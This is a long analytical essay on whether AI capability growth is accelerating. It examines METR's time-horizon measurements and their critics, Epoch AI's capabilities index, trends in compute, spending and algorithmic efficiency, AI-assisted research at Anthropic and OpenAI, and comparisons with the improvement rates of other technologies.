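Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements of how long people take are too poor to support meaningful conclusions from the results. METR recruited most of the engineers it timed through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. It also offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task could win the largest one. For the 97 mid-length tasks in the original set, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR gave some problems from its own software to both outsiders and its own engineers, who knew the code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

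Witkin argues that the errors in the human times are unlikely to be equal across tasks, so they may affect the doubling time. This answers the usual reply that stretching every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. An expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than anyone else, but might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the measured time. Some models had probably also seen solutions in training, since about a third of the collection from which METR drew the mid-length tasks had public solutions. That would have helped them on some tasks but not others.

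ErnestScribbler tested several of these errors in a reanalysis in November 2026, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's original method treats the time people took on each task as exact and ignores their failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widens the margins of error around the horizons by 14%. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that several people failed is probably harder than the successful times suggest.

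The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than its figures indicate, and the true growth would be faster. Witkin's error has the opposite effect, so the two might partly cancel, but nobody has the data to check.

The growth of the past seven years would survive a large error in the lengths of METR's longest tasks, but a smaller error could erase the recent acceleration. If the longest tasks really take a tenth as long as METR thinks and the shortest are exactly right, the horizon has still doubled about 12 times since GPT-2, or once every 7.6 months. If the 27-hour tasks really take a fifth of that time and the one-hour tasks really take an hour, the horizon has doubled only 2.4 times since March 2025, or about once every eight months, which is no faster than before. A factor of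 five is at the low end of the gap that METR found between its own engineers and outsiders, although that gap would have to apply to the long tasks alone to erase the acceleration.

### Epoch AI's index and the test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem because it does not use human times. It also helps compare models released many years apart, which few individual tests can do because early models score near zero on hard tests and later ones score near 100% on easy tests. ECI links the tests through models that took more than one of them, much as a school could compare two exams through pupils who sat both.

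A model's expected score on a test is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With *a* = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, one a unit better should score 73%, and one two units better 88%. Epoch AI chooses the values of *a*, *C* and *D* that best reproduce the known scores of about 200 models on about 50 tests. METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in place of *D*.

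The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. As with IQ, a score of 150 indicates more ability than 130, but not 15% more. According to Nguyen and Fithian, ECI can include many more kinds of test, while a time horizon is easier to understand.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using ECI and three other series: the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests, and results from WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which models have to write working code.

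Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were a line with at most one bend, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and four curves that steepen at various rates.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line because it can follow the noise, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It also dropped observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the best-performing curve changed. Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so one version of the analysis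 filled in the days between releases.

A single straight line predicted badly on ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For time horizons, that speedup would cut a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months, just below METR's later estimate of 3.6 months.

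WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit its code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change.

Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI can therefore conclude that progress sped up on three measures, but it can't tell whether progress settled at a new steady pace or is still accelerating. Any forecast more than a year or two ahead depends heavily on which is true.

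The cause is uncertain too. Within a few months of the first reasoning models, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Around the same time, in 2024, many new tests appeared in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest. If these tests separate such models more sharply than the old ones did, and ECI's formula doesn't fully correct for the difference, ECI could start to rise faster even if the models were improving at a constant rate. METR's set has a similar break between its short single-step tasks and its longer ones. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

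Growth may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capability at Anthropic, as measured by ECI, has grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also reports that METR found AI's own help with research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders can't check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

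### The same series on two axes

How much the eight time horizons in the table seem to accelerate depends on the chart's axis. On an axis marked in hours, the first five models are almost indistinguishable from zero and the last three rise steeply, so nearly all progress seems to have happened since 2025. On an axis marked in doublings, the line rises at a nearly constant slope for six years and then becomes somewhat steeper, with more than two-thirds of the doublings coming before 2025.

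ECI cannot show which picture is right. Its scale depends on the function σ, which Epoch AI chose because it is conventional. Another function of roughly the same shape could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. This would barely change the order of the models, but it would change the distances between them, which any claim of acceleration depends on.

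Hours of human working time have a true zero and equal units, but they give strange results when taken literally as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5 and added about seven hours to the horizon, while all previous work on AI had produced fewer than five. Hardly anyone believes that one routine update contained more progress than the whole earlier history of the field.

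Task length is hard to interpret because the time a person needs can rise very steeply as a task gets slightly harder. A piano student may learn an easy piece in ten minutes but need several weeks for one only a few grades higher. If the student moves up one grade a year, a chart of the hours needed to learn the hardest piece they can play will curve sharply upward, even though their progress through the grades is steady. Task length also depends on who does the task. METR found a 5-to-18-fold gap between its own engineers and outsiders, so the same problem can count as a one-hour task or a ten-hour task depending on whom METR times.

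Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each METR task for AI directly from the successes and failures of 26 models. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

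This unevenness does not explain away the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that ignores task length, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly on the logarithmic scale (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.996). The shape of METR's line therefore does not come from the choice of hours as a label. But the match also means that METR's logarithmic chart works much like an ordinary test score labeled in hours, so it shares the general weaknesses of test scores.

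Outside software, how long a task takes humans may not predict well how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between task length and AI success on video-understanding tasks. A separate study of a broad range of economically useful tasks found the same. For that kind of work, a time horizon would be a poor summary of AI ability even if the human times were exact.

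An employer who pays by the hour can ignore much of this only if the hours on the test correspond to hours of real work.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Google

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks must be scorable by a program, which leaves little room for open-ended questions. They seldom involve other people, limited resources or changing circumstances, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR rated its tasks for such "messiness", and Witkin notes that no model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are long out of date, but the difference between the two halves suggests that horizons should be shorter on real work than on METR's tasks.

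OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports how AI agents performed on tasks that the company's researchers gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents handled 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

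In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the famous charts. He uses each model's ECI score to estimate its horizon on METR's tests at an 80% success rate. The estimates are 33 times longer than the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. For the best model available on September 1, his estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap also widened between June and October, when OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the charts would predict.

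The gap is real, but the largest of these ratios exaggerates it. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from ECI, not measured by METR. METR's November result was at most 27 hours at 50% success, and its 80% horizons have always been far shorter. If the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% one, it is now around 2.7 hours on METR's tests, or about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio is similar at 50% success. An agent that succeeds on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon near that range, and 27 hours is 7 to 14 times as long. These comparisons are rough and involve different models, but both give a gap of about tenfold. At METR's current doubling time, that puts real work about a year behind the tests.

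Naam says critics have objected that ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data. Anthropic has not published comparable figures that would let him rule out the second objection, and he criticizes the company for that.

The objection about impossible tasks matters more for the growth rate. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug in someone else's system. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% to reach 50%. Impossible tasks would therefore keep the 80% horizon low long after the 50% horizon had started to rise quickly.

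OpenAI's own figures fit that pattern. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon has ranged from about a sixth of the 50% horizon, for GPT-4, to a fourteenth, for Claude Opus 4.6. If success at OpenAI falls off with task length at a similar rate, the rise equals between two and three doublings of the 50% horizon in about eight months, or one every three to four months, which is about as fast as on METR's tests. However, the mix of tasks may have changed over that period. OpenAI found in September that its agents were succeeding more often on harder tasks, according to an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers who notice this will probably delegate more difficult work, in which case the success rate understates the improvement.

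On this evidence, AI can handle much longer tasks in tests than in real work, but there is no clear sign that task length is growing more slowly in real work at the 50% level. Naam's data do suggest slower growth at the 80% level, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

Even a correct measure of task length would leave out part of the job. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is different from automating the process they belong to, and he cites software engineering as a precedent. In September 2026 he observed that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, but that they were releasing software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remained unclear. He expects people to delegate anything they understand well enough to specify and to keep the work between tasks, such as deciding what to ask for. A time horizon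 can't measure that work, because every task in METR's set comes with written instructions.

### Work that a program cannot grade

The acceleration is best documented on tasks that are easy to check, because reinforcement learning needs quick feedback on each attempt. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where feedback may take months and may depend on who gives it. Tasks that are easy to check also make good benchmarks, so the tests tend to draw on the areas where models improve fastest.

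METR's November update tries to correct for this with tasks that its staff grade by hand. Kinniment and colleagues report that the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks, which are easier to check. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they remain weaker on these, and METR's staff found none of their designs for new AI evaluations useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall did not surprise him. He welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

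A result of zero useful designs is hard to place on any growth curve, because models far from a useful design and models very close to one would both have scored zero, as would every earlier model. If a later model produces a single design that METR adopts, its score will have risen by an infinite percentage, and on a chart the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. To find out whether it did, METR would have to grade how close the failed designs came to being useful.

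## Growth in computing power, spending and research effort

AI capability can grow quickly because developers have learned to get more progress from the same effort, or because they are putting in far more effort. Franco and colleagues ask whether the acceleration is a change in kind or a change in budget, which can be read as asking which of these explains it. Test scores can't distinguish the two, since a model that cost ten times as much and a model built on a better idea may earn the same score. Records of computing, spending and staff provide better evidence.

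### Training compute since the 1950s

On Roser's chart, training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year for the field's first six decades. That is only slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers therefore got most of their extra computing power from better chips, and spending on the largest models can't have grown much.

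That changed around 2010. Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and recommends summarizing the trend as four- to fivefold a year. Growth in compute for the largest models was faster at first, then slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers in the early 2010s were running experiments that were small for the hardware available, so once they saw that bigger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses newer Epoch AI data, gives about fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute.

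This record shows no sudden jump in the 2020s. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train in 2020. Fourfold yearly growth from there would put the largest model of March 2023 at 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and fivefold growth would put it at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. GPT-4, which came out that month and struck many people as a leap, took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by Epoch AI's estimate, which is within this range.

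Most of the growth in computing used to train AI since 2010 came from higher spending. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), investment in computing hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the computing used in the largest training runs has risen about fourfold a year. Better chips and other factors, such as longer training runs, account for the remaining 1.6-fold a year.

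### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs to reach a given score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how quickly this happens. In one, Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training compute a given score requires has a halving time of 8.4 months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. An estimate for image recognition on ImageNet is nine months, but it is even less certain.

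The growth in *effective compute* is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A halving time of 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold gain a year. If training compute grows fourfold in that year, effective compute grows 4 × 2.7, or about 11-fold. A developer still using last year's algorithms would need about 11 times last year's compute to match this year's model.

| Source of growth | Growth in one year | Doublings in one year |
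|---|---|---|
| More money for hardware | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Better chips and other factors | 1.6-fold | 0.7 |
| Better algorithms | 2.7-fold | 1.4 |
| Effective compute | about 11-fold | 3.4 |

By this count, about 60% of the doublings come from scale, close to Epoch AI's own estimate that about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models came from scale.

Ideas, which seem to account for a large share in the table, also cost money. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that since ChatGPT, the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year and spending on computing 3.7-fold. It weights staff at one-third and computing at two-thirds, roughly their shares of research spending, and so estimates that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If the halving time was constant, each halving took about 2.3 times as much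 effort as the one before. The two sets of figures cover different years, so this is only a rough guide, but the field does not seem to have been getting easier to improve. Up to about 2024, the evidence therefore favors a change in budget as the explanation.

### Chips and capital spending in 2026

The inputs to AI are still growing fast. In October, Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of AI chips has grown by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. If sales keep doubling every nine months, growth in the stock will slow toward 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs have been growing faster than both sales and the stock, so they must be using a larger share of the world's chips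 or lasting longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company totals in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That is 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025, a figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). If their spending kept growing at that pace for five more years, it would reach about $14 trillion in 2031, nearly half the size of today's US economy.

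Better chips provide more computing per dollar and per watt, but not nearly enough to replace growth in spending. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's H100 does about three times as much computing as the older A100, but costs twice as much and uses 1.75 times the power. A buyer who switched got only 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and 1.8 times as much per watt.

Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, while progress on most of Epoch AI's measures of capability sped up. Larger budgets can therefore explain much of the growth in capability but not, by themselves, its acceleration. Developers may have sped up progress by changing how they used their computing power. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training, so they could expand it many times over without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in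 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for the computing used to build still better ones. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This feedback can delay a shortage of money, but it can't remove the limits on power and chips.

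### AI systems as researchers

The other explanation for the acceleration is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Researchers think of ideas, write code to test them, run experiments and build the successful ideas into the next model. If a model can take over some of these steps, each better model speeds up the development of the next one.

OpenAI reported in September that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of developing an automated "research intern" on schedule. This is a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, ran agents that used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

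People still directed much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This fits Franco and colleagues' suggestion that the human contribution moves elsewhere, rather than shrinking, as systems learn more.

A security restriction at OpenAI in August provided some evidence that computing power limits research there. The company required its newest model, Astra, to run only in more secure environments, and the computing allocated to that class of models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. OpenAI expects computing to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

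None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure. He concludes that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

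### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the closest look any outsider has had at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

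The finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure could mean either that the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than other companies do.

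*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said that it was removing information that could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. According to Mowshowitz, these include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says they also include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it has several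 plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. On this account, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nobody credits coding agents with the first case because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may have just scaled up the same kind of training a year later. METR partly agrees, since it also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. They disagree about why the faster pace has lasted, and Anthropic redacted that part of METR's reasoning.

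Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but doubts that it deserves 80% of the credit. Researchers who test more ideas need more computing for experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand the two together. METR's point about training compute does not rule this out, because the computing that goes into experiments is a separate quantity. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

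(research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain. AI's share is then 55% of 80%, or 44%, which is below half, as Tadepalli concludes. The calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments by that factor.

### Does the loop strengthen itself?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, points out that to speed up progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more. At the growth rates in the table above, training compute supplies two doublings of effective compute a year and algorithms supply 1.4. To double the total from 3.4 to 6.8 while training compute grows as before, algorithms would have to supply 4.8 doublings, which means improving about 3.4 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. Because labor is only one input to better algorithms, researchers'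 productivity would have to rise by even more. In Greenblatt's model, it has to rise to about nine times its earlier level if research compute stays on its earlier path.

Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, partly because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain. But if Anthropic has expanded its research computing, as Tadepalli suspects, a 3.4-fold increase in both inputs would be enough. If the true speedup is 1.4 rather than 2, labor alone needs to rise only about 3.4-fold, which is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate.

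A large gain in productivity does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether the loop could speed itself up with fixed computing power, and divides the loop into three stages.

First, a better model has to supply more research labor. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful work.

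Second, more labor has to produce more total research effort, even without more computing for experiments. Some economists expected a shortage of computing to prevent this almost completely. Davidson regards a doubling of progress without faster growth in computing as strong evidence against this view, although Tadepalli would dispute that premise. Computing could still become a bottleneck later. Some of the best algorithms may also work only at larger scale, and researchers would then need larger training runs to discover their benefits.

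Third, more effort has to produce better models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. His argument also applies if one doubts that AI caused the acceleration, because if progress sped up without much extra labor, each unit of effort must have achieved more.

The feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency provides enough extra research labor to produce the next doubling in less time. Otherwise, growth fades unless people add more computing. A rough estimate from the past growth rates of staff, computing and efficiency is that each doubling of efficiency has to bring between 2 and 3.5 doublings of research labor, if labor counts for between one-third and 55% of research effort. Doubled efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a model, which provides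 one doubling of labor. The rest has to come from the copies being better researchers.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favors acceleration but "could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-reinforcing feedback loop.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

If growth in AI capability still comes mainly from money and chips, it has to slow when companies can no longer raise their spending 1.8-fold a year or find the power for new data centers. If it now comes mainly from AI labor, it could continue at the same pace, or even accelerate, after spending levels off. In practice the two cases differ less, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A chip shortage would force companies to divide their computing between these systems, experiments, training and paying customers, though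 better algorithms could still let the same chips support more of each.

The clearest test would be a slowdown in computing power with no slowdown in capability. Chip sales have provided only a weak version of this test since 2023, because they are still growing 2.5-fold a year and developers could draw on existing chips and shift them toward reinforcement learning. A year in which a leading company's total computing power barely grew would be much more informative.

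Measuring efficiency is one test that doesn't require waiting for a shortage. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled while its training compute has grown as before, the computing power it needs to reach a fixed score should now halve about every two and a half months, compared with every 8.4 months in the past. If the halving time has hardly changed, larger training runs or closer tuning to the tests would better explain the apparent speedup.

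Companies could also publish their inputs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. The figures on computing power would help show whether Tadepalli is right about experiments. Comparable figures from several companies would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If it is right, progress should speed up when a company scales up reasoning training, whether or not its researchers rely heavily on agents. A second acceleration at OpenAI, long after its first, would be hard to reconcile with that explanation.

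AI's contribution to research also has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra notes that ideas become harder to find and the number of human staff still grows at about the old rate, so a constant tenfold gain from AI would not be enough. If the gain levels off and progress slows soon afterward, AI labor was probably driving the acceleration but could not sustain it alone, whereas if progress continues at the same speed, something else was probably driving it.

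## AI compared with the fastest-improving technologies of the past

Many technologies besides AI have improved quickly, some of them for decades. Engineers and economists have recorded the cost and performance of dozens of them, in some cases for more than a century. Comparing AI with these records is a harder test than comparing it with its own past of whether its progress has been unusually fast or sudden.

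### Yearly rates of improvement

The cost of a technology tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 62 technologies, including computer memory, aluminum and beer, using inflation-adjusted unit costs over periods of 10 to 39 years. Information technology improved faster than most of the others but followed the same kind of curve.

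They also tested rival explanations of the curve. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls with time:

*c* = *A*e<sup>−*mt*</sup>

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, says that cost falls with experience:

*c* = *Bx*<sup>−*w*</sup>

Here *x* is the total number of units ever produced. The two laws predicted later costs about equally well, because production usually grows exponentially too. If *x* grows as e<sup>*gt*</sup>, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. We therefore can't tell from a steady fall in cost whether time or effort caused it. AI has the same problem, since its budgets have grown exponentially alongside its capability. To separate the two laws, researchers need a technology whose production stops growing, and few technologies in the data come close to that.

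Rates of improvement vary widely among technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) track the price of solar panels from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, so the price halved about every five years. By contrast, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890. US nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive.

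Christopher Magee of MIT and several colleagues have measured performance as well as cost. The table gives Benson and Magee's rates for six of 28 technologies, as reprinted in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017). At a rate of *k*, performance grows as e<sup>*kt*</sup> and doubles every 0.69/*k* years.

| Technology | Rate (*k*) | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
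|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Wireless data transmission | 50.4% | 1.7-fold | 17 months |
| Computer processors | 36.3% | 1.4-fold | 23 months |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 1.3-fold | 28 months |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 1.1-fold | 7 years |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 1.03-fold | 22 years |

Optical transmission improved the fastest of the 28 technologies. The length of tasks that AI can complete on METR's tests doubled every seven months until early 2025 and now doubles every 3.6 months, so at face value AI improves faster than all of them.

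One technology in a much larger survey may be improving as fast as AI. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) covers 1,757 technologies, which together account for 97% of US patents. Most have no performance records, so the researchers estimated their rates from patents. Among 30 technologies with known rates, the faster ones tended to have patents that were more central in the patent citation network, and the researchers used that relationship to predict the other rates. The average rate is 19% a year, and only 201 technologies improve faster than computer chips. The highest estimate, 229% a year, is for software that manages client-server networks. That implies growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's latest figure for AI.

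The 229% estimate for network software is weak evidence of a tie, though. Nobody has measured network software improving at that pace. No technology in Benson and Magee's set exceeds 65%, so the estimate relies on the formula far outside the range where anyone has checked it.

### Why these rates do not form a ranking

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that AI training compute was growing about fourfold a year, faster than three of the fastest expansions in recent history. Mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year at its peak, from 1980 to 1987. Solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015.

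But training compute is a total, so a company can raise it just by spending more, much as a utility can buy twice as many solar panels without the panels themselves improving. Magee's measures avoid this problem because, as *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) explains, they typically express performance per dollar or per unit of some other constraint, such as volume.

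The nearest equivalent for AI is algorithmic efficiency. The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is faster than any of the 28 technologies, even without counting the falling price of computing. At the slow end of the estimate's range, 14.3 months, AI would be slightly behind optical transmission, though including the falling price of computing would probably put it ahead. On the fairest comparison available, AI is probably improving faster than every technology in the set, but by a much smaller margin than METR's latest doubling time suggests.

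Two measures of the same object can grow at different rates. If the width of a telescope's mirror doubles every ten years, its light-collecting area doubles every five. In general, squaring a steadily growing quantity doubles its growth rate, and cubing it triples the rate. Measuring AI by task length may inflate its growth in a similar way. Nagy and colleagues accept that no single number can describe a technology's performance. They use cost because the data are available for many technologies, and they note that even a "unit" changes over time, since a modern transistor has little in common with an early one.

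The choice of years also affects the comparison. According to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2022, halving about every 15 months. At the pace of Moore's law, it would still have been around $70,000. Benson and Magee's average for sequencing, a doubling every 28 months, is about half as fast. AI's best years should be compared with sequencing's best years rather than with an average that includes slower ones.

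The growth in AI training compute stands out more for how long it has lasted than for how fast it is. Genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year for seven years, or about 4,300-fold in total. Training compute grew fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, or about 270 million-fold in total.

The maximum intensity of artificial light has doubled about as many times as the compute used to train AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that light intensity rose by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. That is about 60 doublings. By Our World in Data's figures, training compute doubled about 36 times in the six decades before 2010 and, growing fourfold a year, another 28 times by 2024, for a total of about 64. The two measure different things, but few people outside physics noticed the growth in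 light intensity, which shows that very fast growth need not matter much to anyone.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts, the group behind the board-game records, also studied sudden progress. It calls a jump above an earlier trend a discontinuity and measures the jump by how many years early it came.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the new version is 95 years early. If the old trend was exponential with doubling time *d*, the calculation is

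years early = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(new value / old value) − years elapsed

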